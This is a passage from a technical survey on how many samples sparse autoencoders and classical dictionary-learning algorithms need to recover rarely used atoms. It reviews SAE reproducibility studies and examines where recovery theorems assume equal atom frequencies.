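The exponent also determines how much rarer the rarest atom is than it would be under uniform usage. With α = 1, the ratio of S/K to the rarest atom's frequency, c/K, is the sum computed above, so the atom is about 19 times rarer. With α = 1.5 and the same K and S, it is about 26,000 times rarer. Reaching an expected count of 100 for this atom would take a billion tokens under uniform usage, about 19 billion with α = 1, and about 26 trillion with α = 1.5.

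The figure for α = 1.5 needs a correction, because the formula gives the first two atoms frequencies of 3.8 and 1.35, and a frequency cannot exceed 1. Choi and colleagues cap frequencies at 1 in their synthetic data. Doing so here would leave the ratio at 26,000 but reduce the average number of active atoms from 10 to 6.8. Raising c until the average is 10 again would make the last atom about 15,000 times rarer than under uniform usage. The exponents measured among more frequent latents are closer to 1 than to 1.5.

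### What happens when real autoencoders get less data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on activations from Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They made the smaller training sets by keeping a random 1, 5 or 10 percent of the activations from a long stream of text, so the tokens came from many more documents than an unbroken stretch of the same length would.

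Their strict test pairs the latents of the two dictionaries one to one, maximising the total cosine similarity. It does this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosines exceed 0.7. The table gives the percentage of shared latents.

| Model and SAE type | 5 million tokens | 25 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
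|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |

Reconstruction approached the reference much earlier. One measure of it is the share of the language model's predictive performance that remains when the SAE's output replaces the original activations. For a Gemma-2-2B BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents and 80 active per token, this share was 0.979 after 5 million tokens and 0.987 after 500 million. Several other benchmark scores barely changed with more data, or rose and fell without a trend.

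Vafaii and colleagues found something similar with a new training method, which needed only about 6 million tokens to match Gemma Scope at detecting given concepts with a single latent. In the example dictionary, about 32,000 atoms would have occurred at least 100 times in that many tokens. Those atoms could be enough to score well on a benchmark that tests fairly common concepts.

Ghosh and colleagues give one match percentage for each dictionary and do not break it down by activation frequency. Rarity seems to explain at most part of the failure to match, given how often the latents occur. With 80 of 16,384 latents active per token, the average latent is active about 24,000 times in 5 million tokens. At four times the width, it is active about 6,100 times. By the oracle calculation with r = 79, a latent needs only 76 occurrences to reach a cosine of 0.7. Most latents must have occurred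 far more often than that, yet almost none of them matched.

Part of the gap may come from differences in training length. The paper describes the number of optimisation steps as fixed across budgets, but also says that training uses each selected activation once. These statements are hard to reconcile, because with batches of 2,048, one pass through 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps and one pass through 500 million takes about 244,000. If the smaller runs did take fewer steps, the table shows the combined effect of less data and less training.

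A study of SAEs that differ only in their random seed also suggests that the number of occurrences is not the main limit for most latents. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m, each with 8,192 latents. They called a latent stable if both of the other SAEs had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They excluded latents that had a match in only one of the other SAEs, and those that activated fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million test tokens. Of the remaining latents, 15 percent were stable after 50 million training tokens and 76 percent after a billion. Because 64 latents are active per token, the average latent had already been active about 390,000 times by 50 million tokens.

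Raising the number of active latents from 64 to 256 per token gave the average latent four times as many occurrences. After a billion tokens, however, the share of all latents that were stable fell from 64 to 3 percent. Many latents had stopped activating by then, but even among those still in use, only about 16 percent were stable.

Lim and colleagues found that a latent's frequency alone weakly predicted whether it would be stable, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. How closely a latent's nearest neighbours surround it in the dictionary was a much better predictor, at 0.82. But the minimum of 100 activations excludes latents rarer than about one token in 13,000, and a latent at that limit would still have been active about 76,000 times during training. The weak effect of frequency was therefore measured only on latents that had plenty of data, and it provides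 little evidence about features that occur a few dozen times.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds. Latents that reappeared in at most 5 percent of the other SAEs were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for those that reappeared in at least 95 percent. The less reproducible latents were active less often, as expected, but an average of about one token in 550 is still far from rare.

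An occurrence count is thus more useful for ruling out recovery than for establishing it. An atom with an expected count of 2 is very unlikely to be recovered from that dataset by any method. An expected count of 20,000 provides enough data, but success still depends on the training method and on how distinct the atom is from its neighbours.

### Why agreement between dictionaries is not recovery

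Ghosh and colleagues used another trained SAE as their reference, so their percentages measure agreement between two learned dictionaries. Such agreement can coincide with recovery under favourable conditions. *Position* (2025), which argues for prioritising consistent features, ran a synthetic experiment with 16 true atoms in 8 dimensions, three of them active in each of 50,000 samples. The agreement between TopK SAEs converged to their agreement with the true atoms. But the SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were atoms, and all atoms were equally common, so each occurred more than 9,000 times.

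Two dictionaries can also agree because they started from the same initial weights. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that decoder directions often stay close to their random initial values during training. When they forced every direction in a Gemma-2-2B SAE to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its initial value, explained variance was still about 0.79, compared with 0.85 for ordinary training. If two SAEs start from the same weights and each latent keeps a cosine of 0.85 with its initial direction while drifting in unrelated ways, the two copies of each latent will have a cosine of about 0.72 with each other, which is enough to pass the test at 0.7 even if the SAEs have learned nothing in common.

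The runs in the study by Ghosh and colleagues seem to share a starting point. In two of their three example pairs of latents from ReLU SAEs, both latents have the same index number, which would be very unlikely if the dictionaries had been initialised independently. One of these two pairs has an average cosine below 0.2. Its first latent responds to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, and its second to mathematical formatting. A shared start could also inflate the strict percentages, because a latent that stopped activating early in both runs would hardly have moved and would look like a perfect match.

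The theorem in the same paper has a similar limitation. Under its assumptions, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same directions as the data grow. One assumption is that all the best solutions of the training objective have the same directions, possibly in a different order. These directions need not be the true atoms, and the theorem doesn't give the number of tokens at which a feature of a given frequency would become stable.

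Partial recovery is possible despite disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues found that their unstable latents did not reappear individually, but the spaces those latents spanned together did. In synthetic data where the true atoms lay in a low-dimensional space, SAEs recovered that space but not the individual atoms. This might be enough for an analyst who only needs to know that a region of activation space is in use, but it would not be enough for someone looking for one particular rare feature.

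Finally, the percentages are shares of latents, so they do not count atoms that neither SAE has learned. If the example dictionary were real, two SAEs with 16,384 latents each could match perfectly, with every latent a true atom, and both would still lack more than 99.98 percent of the atoms.

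## Finding where a recovery proof assumes equal usage

Counting how often an atom occurs can show that recovery is impossible, but guaranteeing recovery takes a theorem about a particular algorithm. The classical theorems fix the atoms' frequencies in a line or two of the data model, and it is hard to tell from their final statements why the proofs need this assumption. To judge whether such a theorem could extend to rare atoms, we have to find the step of the proof that uses the assumption and substitute a rare atom's frequency there.

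Much of the early work used one of three ideas. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) searched for sparse vectors by linear programming in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*. Arora and colleagues grouped samples that share an atom, and so did Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013) in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*. Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014) looked for directions in which a high moment of the data peaks in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*. The table gives their conditions, where K is the number of atoms, d is the number of dimensions and S is the number of active atoms per sample.

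| Source | Dictionary | Activation of atoms | Active atoms allowed | Samples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | Square (K = d), invertible, no noise | Each independently, with one probability θ | θ from 2/K to α/√K, so at most order √K atoms | Order K² log² K |
| Arora and colleagues | Incoherent | Each with probability of order S/K | Order of the smaller of K^(2/5) and √d/(μ log d) | Order (K²/S²) log K for the grouping step |
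| Agarwal and colleagues | Incoherent, no noise | S atoms, uniformly at random | Order of the smaller of d^(1/4) and K^(1/4) | Order K(log K + log d) |
| Barak and colleagues | Unit-length atoms, no incoherence | Every coefficient has the same q-th moment | A small constant fraction of K | Polynomial in d, with a degree of order q |

All four also assume that positive and negative coefficients balance out.

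### Sparse rows in a square dictionary

The N samples form the columns of a matrix Y, and their coefficients form the columns of a matrix X, so Y = ΦX. Row i of X lists the coefficient of atom i in every sample. If the dictionary Φ is square and invertible, the rows of X and the rows of Y span the same space, so one can look for the rows of X among the linear combinations of the rows of Y.

Spielman and colleagues look for the sparsest combinations of rows. In their model, a row of X has about θN nonzero entries. With high probability, no row has more than (10/9)θN nonzero entries, while every combination of two or more rows has at least (11/9)θN. This gap determines the dictionary once N is of order K log K. When θ is of order 1/K, no method could recover the dictionary from fewer samples, because some atom would probably never occur.

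The same θ appears on both sides of the gap. Suppose instead that atom A has a frequency of 0.1, and atoms B and C each have a frequency of 0.001. The sum of rows B and C has about 0.002N nonzero entries, fifty times fewer than row A. The uniqueness theorem compares dictionaries by the row with the most nonzero entries, which here is row A. We can therefore replace row B with the sum of rows B and C, and atom C with atom C minus atom B, without changing the data or the maximum number of nonzero entries in a row. Both this false dictionary and the true one satisfy the criterion, however many samples there are.

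Counting the nonzero entries in all rows together would exclude the false dictionary, because its new row has twice as many nonzero entries as the old one. With a better criterion, this part of the proof seems not to need equal usage. The original criterion also excludes this swap if no atom is twice as frequent as another.

The algorithm itself is harder to repair. Finding the sparsest combination is computationally hard, so the algorithm instead solves a linear program that minimises the sum of absolute values. A constraint built from one sample, or from the sum of two, excludes the all-zero solution. For each atom i in that sample, dividing row i by the atom's coefficient b_i gives a candidate solution with an objective value proportional to π_i/|b_i|.

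With equal frequencies, the candidate with the lowest objective value is the atom with the largest coefficient, and over many samples every atom has the lowest value at least once. With unequal frequencies, an atom that is a thousand times rarer than the others has an objective value a thousand times lower. The program then tends to return the rarest atom in the sample and may never return a very common one, so unequal usage here makes the frequent atoms harder to recover.

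To exclude solutions that involve atoms absent from the chosen sample, the proof also uses a lower bound on the average size of a weighted sum of coefficients. Because all atoms have the same θ, swapping two of them leaves this average unchanged, so the proof only has to check equal weights. If frequencies differ and θ is their average, the bound is false for any atom with a frequency below θ/(4√S). With ten active atoms (S = 10), this includes any atom more than about 13 times rarer than average.

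Replacing θ with the smallest frequency restores the bound, but every frequency must then lie between 2/K and α/√K. For 768 atoms, the largest allowed frequency is about 14α times the smallest, where α is a constant that the theorem does not specify. If the frequencies are Zipfian, the largest is 768 times the smallest. Frequencies within a constant factor of one another would probably change only the constants in the proof, but the proof fails for frequencies with a long tail.

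Later work on the same algorithm reduced the number of samples needed but kept this assumption. *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* (2016) proves that a modified version succeeds with order K log K samples. Both this paper and *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm* (2016) use a single θ.

### Pairs of samples that share an atom

The clustering methods build a graph with one node per sample and connect two samples when their inner product is large enough to indicate a shared atom. A random pair shares atom i with probability π_i², so an atom that is ten times rarer is shared by a hundredth as many pairs.

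Such pairs still exist in a large dataset. In 8 billion tokens from the example dictionary, the one-in-a-million atom occurs about 8,000 times, which gives 32 million pairs. The rarest atom, with 42 expected occurrences, gives fewer than 900. The difficulty is finding them among all the other pairs.

Under uniform usage, each atom accounts for about the same share of the edges. Arora and colleagues rely on this when they show that a random edge comes from a given atom alone with probability of order 1/K, so order K log² K random edges are enough to find every atom. Under the power law of the example dictionary, about 40 percent of all pairs of samples share at least one atom, usually a very common one, and about one edge in 400 billion comes from the one-in-a-million atom. Agarwal and colleagues go through every edge instead of drawing them at random, but 8 billion tokens would give about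 10^19 edges.

A second difficulty arises when the algorithm gathers the samples that contain a given atom. Agarwal and colleagues start from two "anchor" samples that share exactly one atom and collect every sample with an edge to both. Most of these samples should contain the shared atom, but some connect to both anchors only because they share one atom with the first and a different atom with the second.

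The proof assumes uniform usage at the step where it compares the two probabilities. A new sample contains the shared atom with probability S/K and connects by coincidence with probability at most S⁴/K². The second probability is therefore at most S³/K times the first, which is 1/100,000 when ten of 100 million atoms are active.

For a rare atom, π_i replaces S/K, while the chance of a coincidence depends on the other atoms in the anchors. Suppose both anchors contain the one-in-a-million atom, and each also contains an atom with a frequency of 1 in 100 that the other anchor lacks. A new sample contains both of these common atoms with probability 1 in 10,000, so the group has a hundred coincidental members for every true one.

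To screen out bad groups, the algorithm splits the group into pairs and accepts it only if more than 61 in 64 pairs have an edge. The coincidental members all contain the same two common atoms, and with coefficients of ±1 the contributions of these atoms cancel in about half of the pairs. The algorithm therefore rejects the group and fails to recover the rare atom. More data would not help, because the numbers of true and coincidental members grow at the same rate.

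Arora and colleagues test three samples at a time and treat them as sharing an atom if at least NS/(10K) other samples connect to all three. That threshold is a tenth of the number of samples that contain an atom of average frequency. In the example dictionary, about 47 percent of the atoms are too rare to reach it. A lower threshold would accept more triples whose connections are coincidences caused by common atoms.

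Frequencies that differ by at most a constant factor cause no problem here, and the theorem of Arora and colleagues explicitly allows them. Agarwal and colleagues also expect their analysis to extend beyond random supports, under a suitable condition limiting the overlap between the groups of samples for different atoms. A power law with a long tail violates any such condition for its rare atoms, so these algorithms need some form of near-equal usage.

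### Peaks in a high moment

Barak and colleagues don't use pairs. They take the inner product of every sample with a unit vector u, raise it to an even power q and average the results. If u is an atom, the samples that contain it have large inner products, and the high power makes them dominate the average.

The model fixes the scale by requiring the average of x_i^q to equal 1 for every atom i. It also requires mixed averages, such as that of x_i^(q/2)·x_j^(q/2) for two different atoms, to be at most a small number τ. The expected value of the quantity above then differs from

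(φ_1·u)^q + (φ_2·u)^q + … + (φ_K·u)^q

by at most τσ^q·q^q. Here σ measures how overcomplete the dictionary is and equals K/d when the atoms are spread evenly. Each atom gives a peak of height about 1, and if τ is small enough, every peak stands above the error. The algorithm locates the peaks with a sequence of convex optimisation problems. Its running time is polynomial if τ falls as a power of d, and somewhat more than polynomial if τ is a constant.

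A footnote relaxes the requirement so that the average of x_i^q only has to lie between two constants c and C. If every atom has the same distribution of nonzero coefficients, this average is proportional to the atom's frequency π_i, so frequencies within a constant factor of one another are again acceptable.

If the frequencies are unequal and the data are scaled so that the most frequent atom has a peak of height 1, atom i has a peak of height π_i/π_1. In the example dictionary, with independent activations and coefficients of ±1, the one-in-a-million atom has a peak of height about 0.0000019. The mixed average for the two most frequent atoms is about 0.26, so τ must be at least that large. This is about 140,000 times the height of the rare atom's peak, even before τ is multiplied by σ^q·q^q. More data does not reduce τ, because it describes the distribution and not the sample.

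This error bound covers the worst possible direction, so the rare atom's peak may exist even though the theorem cannot guarantee it. Suppose ten active atoms have equal strength and are nearly orthogonal in 2,304 dimensions. In the direction of the rare atom, the fourth moment of the other atoms' contributions is roughly 0.00006, about 60 times what the rare atom adds. The eighth moment is roughly 0.00000004, about 1/25 of what the rare atom adds. High moments can therefore make rare atoms visible in a favourable dictionary, but Barak and colleagues do not assume incoherence, so they cannot use this. The number of samples their theorem requires also grows steeply with q.

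### Whether rescaling can restore equal usage

Strictly, the moment method assumes equal moments rather than equal frequencies. For q = 4, an atom that is 10,000 times rarer than another satisfies the assumption if its coefficients are ten times as large. This suggests equalizing the moments by multiplying the rare atom's coefficients by a constant and dividing the atom by the same constant, which leaves the data unchanged.

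All moments are then equal, but the atoms now have different lengths. The height of a peak is the q-th power of the atom's length, which gives the same ratio π_i/π_1 as before. With q = 8, the one-in-a-million atom is about 1/5 as long as the most frequent atom, and with q = 4 it is about 1/27 as long.

For dictionaries of this kind, the algorithm of Barak and colleagues finds the longest atoms. A modified version also finds shorter ones by gradually lowering the threshold for what counts as a peak, but it requires low coherence, below a limit that depends on the ratio of the atoms' lengths. Rescaling therefore removes the theorem's main advantage, which was that it did not require incoherence.

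In the clustering method, rescaling the atoms does not change how often two samples share one. Agarwal and colleagues say that assuming unit-length atoms loses no generality, but they also require all nonzero coefficients to lie between fixed bounds. If the largest coefficient is R times the smallest, their error bound grows by a factor of R², and the part of the sparsity limit that depends on d shrinks by a factor of R.

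Rescaling does not affect the linear program. Multiplying row i by a number multiplies both its sum of absolute values and the coefficient b_i, so the candidate's cost stays the same.

Oversampling data points that contain rare atoms would make usage more equal, but it requires a way to recognise those data points before the atoms are known.

### A lower bound that concerns total error

The theorems above give sufficient sample sizes. *Performance Limits of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding* (Jung, Eldar and Görtz, 2014) studies how accurate any algorithm can be by bounding the minimax risk, which is the expected error of the best possible algorithm on the dictionary that is hardest for it.

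In their model, each sample has S active atoms chosen uniformly at random, normally distributed coefficients and added noise. SNR is the variance of a nonzero coefficient divided by the variance of the noise in one dimension. The true dictionary lies within a distance r of a reference dictionary that the algorithm knows, with r at most 1/√K. The expected squared error is then at least the smaller of

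r²/16 and K²/(5120·N·S·SNR).

With constant sparsity and noise, the second term is of order K²/N. Jung and colleagues take this to suggest that learning needs order K² samples. The error in the theorem is a sum over all K atoms, so this is not the number of samples needed to find each atom. Dividing by K gives an average error of 1/(5120·SNR·Nπ) per atom, where π = S/K is the common frequency. The error per atom is therefore inversely proportional to the number of occurrences, as in the oracle calculation, and keeping it fixed takes a number of samples proportional to K.

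Because r is at most 1/√K, the first term also keeps the bound from exceeding 1/(16K). With 3,200 atoms, even if all of this error fell on one atom, that atom's cosine similarity with the truth would still be about 0.99999. The theorem therefore describes how precisely one can refine a dictionary that is already nearly correct, but it cannot show that an atom falls below a similarity threshold such as 0.8 or 0.9.

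The bound is consistent with the smaller sample sizes for exact recovery in a square dictionary, because those results assume no noise and the bound's second term goes to zero as SNR grows. The bound is also far from tight. Even if every coefficient is known, fitting the atoms by least squares gives an error of about d/(SNR·Nπ) per atom for large N, which is 5120·d times the bound.

The theorem assumes that every atom has frequency S/K, so it does not cover rare atoms. Replacing S/K with π_i in the per-atom error gives only a heuristic estimate. For the example dictionary, the total error is then about 9.5 times its value under uniform usage, and the rarest atom's error is 19 times its value under uniform usage. The theorem would not apply to that dictionary even with uniform usage, because it requires at least 79,000 dimensions for ten active atoms out of 100 million.

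### Generalisation bounds for reconstruction

Jung and colleagues justify their error measure by relating it to prediction error. If all atoms are used equally often, predicting with the true coefficients and the learned dictionary gives an average squared error of S/K times the coefficient variance times the total squared error of the atoms. Accurate prediction then implies accurate atoms on average. With unequal frequencies, each atom's squared error is weighted by its usage probability π_i instead of S/K, so a rare atom can be completely wrong and barely affect the prediction error.

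Another group of theorems has "sample complexity" in the title but bounds only an average reconstruction error. *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning* (2010) asks how well a dictionary fitted to N samples represents new data from the same source. If each new vector may use S atoms and the atoms are close enough to orthogonal, the difference between the error on the samples and the expected error on new data is of order

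√(dK·log(NS)/N).

The paper also derives rates of order 1/N for the same average. *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations* (Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues, 2013) extends this kind of analysis to several related methods. Its bound on the gap between the average loss on the samples and the expected loss is proportional to √(log N/N) and holds for all permitted dictionaries at once.

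These theorems do not require equal usage, so they can hold for power-law data. But they only compare two averages of the same cost, and a missing rare atom hardly changes either one. For 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, 8 billion samples of length 1 and ten active atoms, the first bound is about 0.34, ignoring its unknown constant. Leaving out one atom with a frequency of one in a million raises the average error by about 0.0000003, which is about a million times smaller than the bound.

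N would have to be about 2·10^22 for the bound to be as small as that difference. Even then, the bound would only guarantee that the error on the samples is close to the error on new data. Spielman and colleagues note that such bounds do not directly imply that the true dictionary is unique, or that an efficient algorithm can recover it.

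## Using guarantees that allow unequal usage

The guarantees for the linear program, the clustering methods and the moment method fail when some atoms are far rarer than others. Ruetz and Schnass's 2023 theorem still holds in that case, for two algorithms that improve a dictionary step by step. However, the number of samples it requires rises with the cube of 1/π_min, where π_min is the frequency of the rarest atom. The starting dictionary must also be close to the true one, or at least point clearly towards it.

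### Random supports with unequal frequencies

The simplest random model with unequal frequencies is Poisson sampling. Each atom i is active independently with its own probability p_i, and these probabilities add up to S. A sample then has S active atoms on average, but the number varies. Rejective sampling draws supports in the same way but keeps only those with exactly S atoms. Ruetz and Schnass use it because they need exactly S active atoms in every sample.

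Discarding supports changes the atoms' frequencies. Suppose three atoms have parameters 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and we keep only the supports with exactly one atom (S = 1). The atoms then have frequencies of about 0.596, 0.255 and 0.149, so the most common atom becomes more common and the others become rarer. The observable frequency π_i therefore differs from the parameter p_i unless all atoms are equally frequent.

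*Bounds for matrices of inclusion probabilities in rejective sampling* (2022) makes this model usable in proofs by replacing many exact equalities from the uniform case with inequalities that hold up to modest constants. For example, two atoms occur together at most as often as they would if they were independent. Ruetz and Schnass require every p_i to be at most 1/6, so that π_i lies between (5/6)p_i and 2p_i.

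In the rest of their data model, the magnitudes of the nonzero coefficients lie between two fixed bounds and follow the same distribution for every atom. Each coefficient has a random sign, and there is no noise.

### Two alternating algorithms

Both algorithms start from a guessed dictionary, with one guessed atom for each true atom, and alternate between estimating the coefficients and updating the dictionary. They estimate the coefficients by thresholding, which means taking the inner product of a sample with every guessed atom, keeping the S atoms with the largest absolute inner products, and fitting those atoms to the sample by least squares.

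The Method of Optimal Directions (MOD) then computes the dictionary that minimises the total squared error for these coefficients, and rescales every atom to length 1. Online Dictionary Learning (ODL) takes one gradient step on the same error, with a separate step size for each atom, and rescales the same way. Ruetz and Schnass note that ODL is nearly identical to a common approximation of K-SVD, a standard algorithm for images.

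MOD and K-SVD originally used orthogonal matching pursuit instead of thresholding. That method picks atoms one at a time and, after each pick, subtracts the sample's projection onto the span of the chosen atoms. In *Compressed Sensing and Dictionary Learning with non-uniform support distribution*, Ruetz argues that this extra computation brings no advantage while the dictionary is only approximately right. Simulations in the thesis also suggest that thresholding is better at avoiding wrong solutions.

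### Why one update lands near the true dictionary

Let X hold the true coefficients and X̂ the estimated ones. Since the data are Y = ΦX, the MOD update before rescaling is

ΦXX̂ᵀ(X̂X̂ᵀ)⁻¹.

Every updated atom is thus a combination of true atoms. The update works if each combination consists almost entirely of the right atom.

Suppose thresholding has found the correct supports. Let α_i be the cosine similarity between guess i and true atom i, and let β be the average squared size of a nonzero coefficient. The estimated coefficient of atom i is then about α_i times the true one. Averaged over many samples, the i-th diagonal entry of XX̂ᵀ is about π_i·α_i·β, and that of X̂X̂ᵀ is about π_i·α_i²·β. The off-diagonal entries of both matrices are much smaller, because the products of different coefficients have random signs and tend to cancel, and because two given atoms rarely occur together.

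Dividing one diagonal entry by the other leaves 1/α_i, so the updated atom is about φ_i/α_i, and rescaling turns it into φ_i. For example, a guess whose cosine with φ_i is 0.5 updates to roughly 2φ_i, which rescales to φ_i. For ODL, the result before rescaling is about π_i·α_i·β·φ_i, which points in the same direction.

An atom's frequency cancels in MOD. In ODL it affects only the length of the update, and rescaling removes that effect. Alternating minimisation therefore tolerates unequal usage much better than the clustering methods. The systematic contamination of a rare atom also does not grow as the atom gets rarer. A common atom i enters the update of a rare atom j in proportion to π_i times their similarity, because π_i is roughly the fraction of signals using j that also use i.

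Rarity causes two other problems. Only about Nπ_j samples contain atom j, so its average is noisy. Thresholding must also be extremely reliable. If an atom occurs once in 190 million tokens and thresholding wrongly detects it equally often, half of the samples that determine its update do not contain it. The proof therefore requires the probability of a wrong support to be much smaller than π_min^(3/2). This requirement affects the theorem's conditions only through a logarithm, because in this model the probability of an error falls very fast as the atoms become better separated.

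### The error measure and the conditions

Ruetz and Schnass measure the distance between a guessed dictionary Ψ and the true dictionary Φ by the larger of two numbers:

δ(Ψ, Φ) = max{ ‖(Ψ − Φ)D‖, max_i ‖ψ_i − φ_i‖ }.

Here D is the diagonal matrix with entries √π_i, and ‖·‖ around a matrix is its operator norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. If all nonzero coefficients are ±1, the square of the weighted norm ‖(Ψ − Φ)D‖ is the largest average squared error along any single direction from reconstructing the data with the true coefficients and the guessed atoms. A wrong rare atom barely affects this norm, but its full error counts toward the largest distance between paired atoms. A small δ therefore means that every atom is accurate, including the rarest.

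The theorem requires the true dictionary's coherence to be at most of order 1/log K and ‖ΦD‖ to be at most of order 1/√(log K). With coefficients of ±1, ‖ΦD‖² is the average squared size of the data along the direction where that average is largest. This is at least as large as the frequency of the most common atom, so that frequency must also be at most of order 1/log K. For K = 100 million atoms, 1/log K is about 0.054.

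The starting dictionary can qualify in two ways. It can lie within a distance of order 1/log K of the true one, which for 100 million atoms means cosines of about 0.9985 between starting atoms and their true atoms. It can also lie much further away, with starting atoms almost at right angles to their true atoms, if it meets two conditions. The starting atoms must have low coherence among themselves, and the smallest similarity between a starting atom and its own true atom must exceed the largest similarity between any starting atom and a wrong true atom by a factor of order log K.

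Ruetz and Schnass doubt that one can drop this separation condition for overcomplete dictionaries, because there are well-behaved starting points from which both algorithms converge to a wrong dictionary. *Dictionary learning* (Schnass, 2018) describes such failures for a related algorithm. The true dictionary had 48 equally frequent atoms in 32 dimensions, with two active per sample. The algorithm found 46 of the atoms in four of ten runs from random starts, and 44 in the other six. For every two missing atoms, the learned dictionary contained one atom twice and one equal mixture of the two missing atoms. These dictionaries are stable, so further iterations do not correct them.

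### Why frequent atoms need to be less coherent

The weighted norms come from earlier work by the same two researchers. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* asks when the atoms in a random support are nearly at right angles to one another, so that least squares can separate their coefficients. Besides the ordinary coherence, the answer depends on the largest value, over all atoms i, of

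Σ_j p_j·⟨φ_i, φ_j⟩², where j runs over the other atoms.

This sum is the average total squared similarity between atom i and the other atoms that Poisson sampling selects. Each squared similarity is weighted by how often the other atom occurs, so an atom with p = 0.1 and a similarity of 0.001 to φ_i adds as much as an atom with p = 0.000001 and a similarity of about 0.32. Common atoms therefore have to be nearly orthogonal to all the others, while rare atoms can be more similar to one another, up to the limit on ordinary coherence.

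A rare feature that is a special case of a common one would violate this condition. If the common atom has a frequency of 0.05 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the rare atom, it alone adds 0.0125 to the rare atom's sum. All the other atoms together would add only about 0.0043 if they were random directions in 2,304 dimensions with ten active on average. The rare atom adds almost nothing to the common atom's sum, so the common atom can be well separated from the atoms usually active with it even though the rare atom is not well separated from its own.

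### How many samples the theorem requires

Each iteration uses a fresh batch of samples. If the conditions hold, one iteration shrinks an error that is still above the target δ to at most three quarters of its size, with high probability. Reducing the error tenfold takes eight or nine iterations at this rate. The batch size has to be of the order of

ρ²·log K/δ², where ρ = 2κ²S²R²/(α²·π_min^(3/2)).

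R is the ratio of the largest to the smallest coefficient, α is the smallest cosine between a guess and its true atom, and κ² is a constant of at least 2 that limits how large the estimated coefficients may be. Ruetz and Schnass summarise the batch size as

N ≈ log K/(π_min³·δ²).

This shorthand omits a factor of S⁴R⁴. With ten active atoms, S⁴ is 10,000, and if the largest coefficient is ten times the smallest, R⁴ is also 10,000.

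They call this bound "a little too pessimistic" and expect, but do not prove, that log K/(π_min^(3/2)·δ) samples would be enough. The table compares the frequency factors in the two expressions with the number of tokens in which the rarest atom occurs once on average, for both the example dictionary and a uniform dictionary of the same size and sparsity.

| Frequency factor | Meaning | Uniform usage | Example dictionary |
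|---|---|---|---|
| 1/π_min | One expected occurrence | 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁸ |
| 1/π_min^(3/2) | Expected by Ruetz and Schnass, not proved | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10¹² |
| 1/π_min³ | Proved to suffice, with the other factors | 10²¹ | 7 × 10²⁴ |

The rarest atom in the example dictionary is 19 times rarer than it would be under uniform usage. This makes the proved requirement about 6,900 times as large and the expected requirement about 83 times as large.

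The two larger factors come from sufficient conditions, so they do not imply that recovery with less data is impossible. Only the first row suggests a point below which recovery is impossible, because the atom probably never occurs in far fewer than 1/π_min tokens. Between 2 × 10⁸ and 7 × 10²⁴, the theorem does not settle whether recovery is possible. The bound is loose even for equal frequencies, since *Convergence radius and sample complexity of ITKM algorithms for dictionary learning* (Schnass, 2015) needed only about K·log K/δ² samples for related algorithms, and K here is 10⁸, not 10²¹.

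Much of the excess comes from replacing a variance with a larger upper bound. The proof uses Bernstein's inequality to show that an average over samples is close to its expected value. The inequality uses the largest possible contribution r of one sample and the variance of the contributions, but Ruetz and Schnass replace the variance with r². For a rare atom, this is a large overestimate. Suppose an atom occurs in one of every million samples, and a sample contributes a million if it contains the atom and zero otherwise. The average is then 1 and the variance is about a million, but r² is a trillion. Ruetz and Schnass point out that bounding the variance separately would lower the required number of samples.

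The bound can also be solved for how rare an atom may be in a given dataset. With 8 billion samples per iteration, δ = 0.1 (a cosine of 0.995), log K = 10 and all hidden factors set to 1, the proved bound covers dictionaries whose rarest atom occurs at least once in 200 tokens. The expected bound would cover atoms that occur once in about 190,000 tokens. The more generous oracle calculation, with ten active atoms, gives about one in 9 million.

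### Where language models violate the assumptions

The limit of 1/6 on the sampling parameters rules out frequencies above 1/3, because π_i is at most twice p_i. The two most frequent latents that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small exceed 1/3, as does the most common atom of the example dictionary. Only a few atoms violate the limit, and one could first remove their directions from the data, as Sun and colleagues did with very frequent latents. But this also removes part of every other atom that overlaps with those directions.

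The coherence condition is harder to satisfy. Among 100 million random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.17, three times the 0.054 that the shorthand allows. The constants make the conditions stricter still. Ruetz and Schnass show that one of them, C, is at most 42. With that value and the most favourable choices elsewhere, the example dictionary would need a coherence below about 0.00009, and its most common atom could have a frequency of at most about one in 1.9 million. But any dictionary with many more atoms than its 2,304 dimensions has a coherence of at least about 0.02, so the theorem as written covers no dictionary of this shape, even with equal frequencies. Its constants are probably not the best possible, so it is more useful for showing how the requirements scale.

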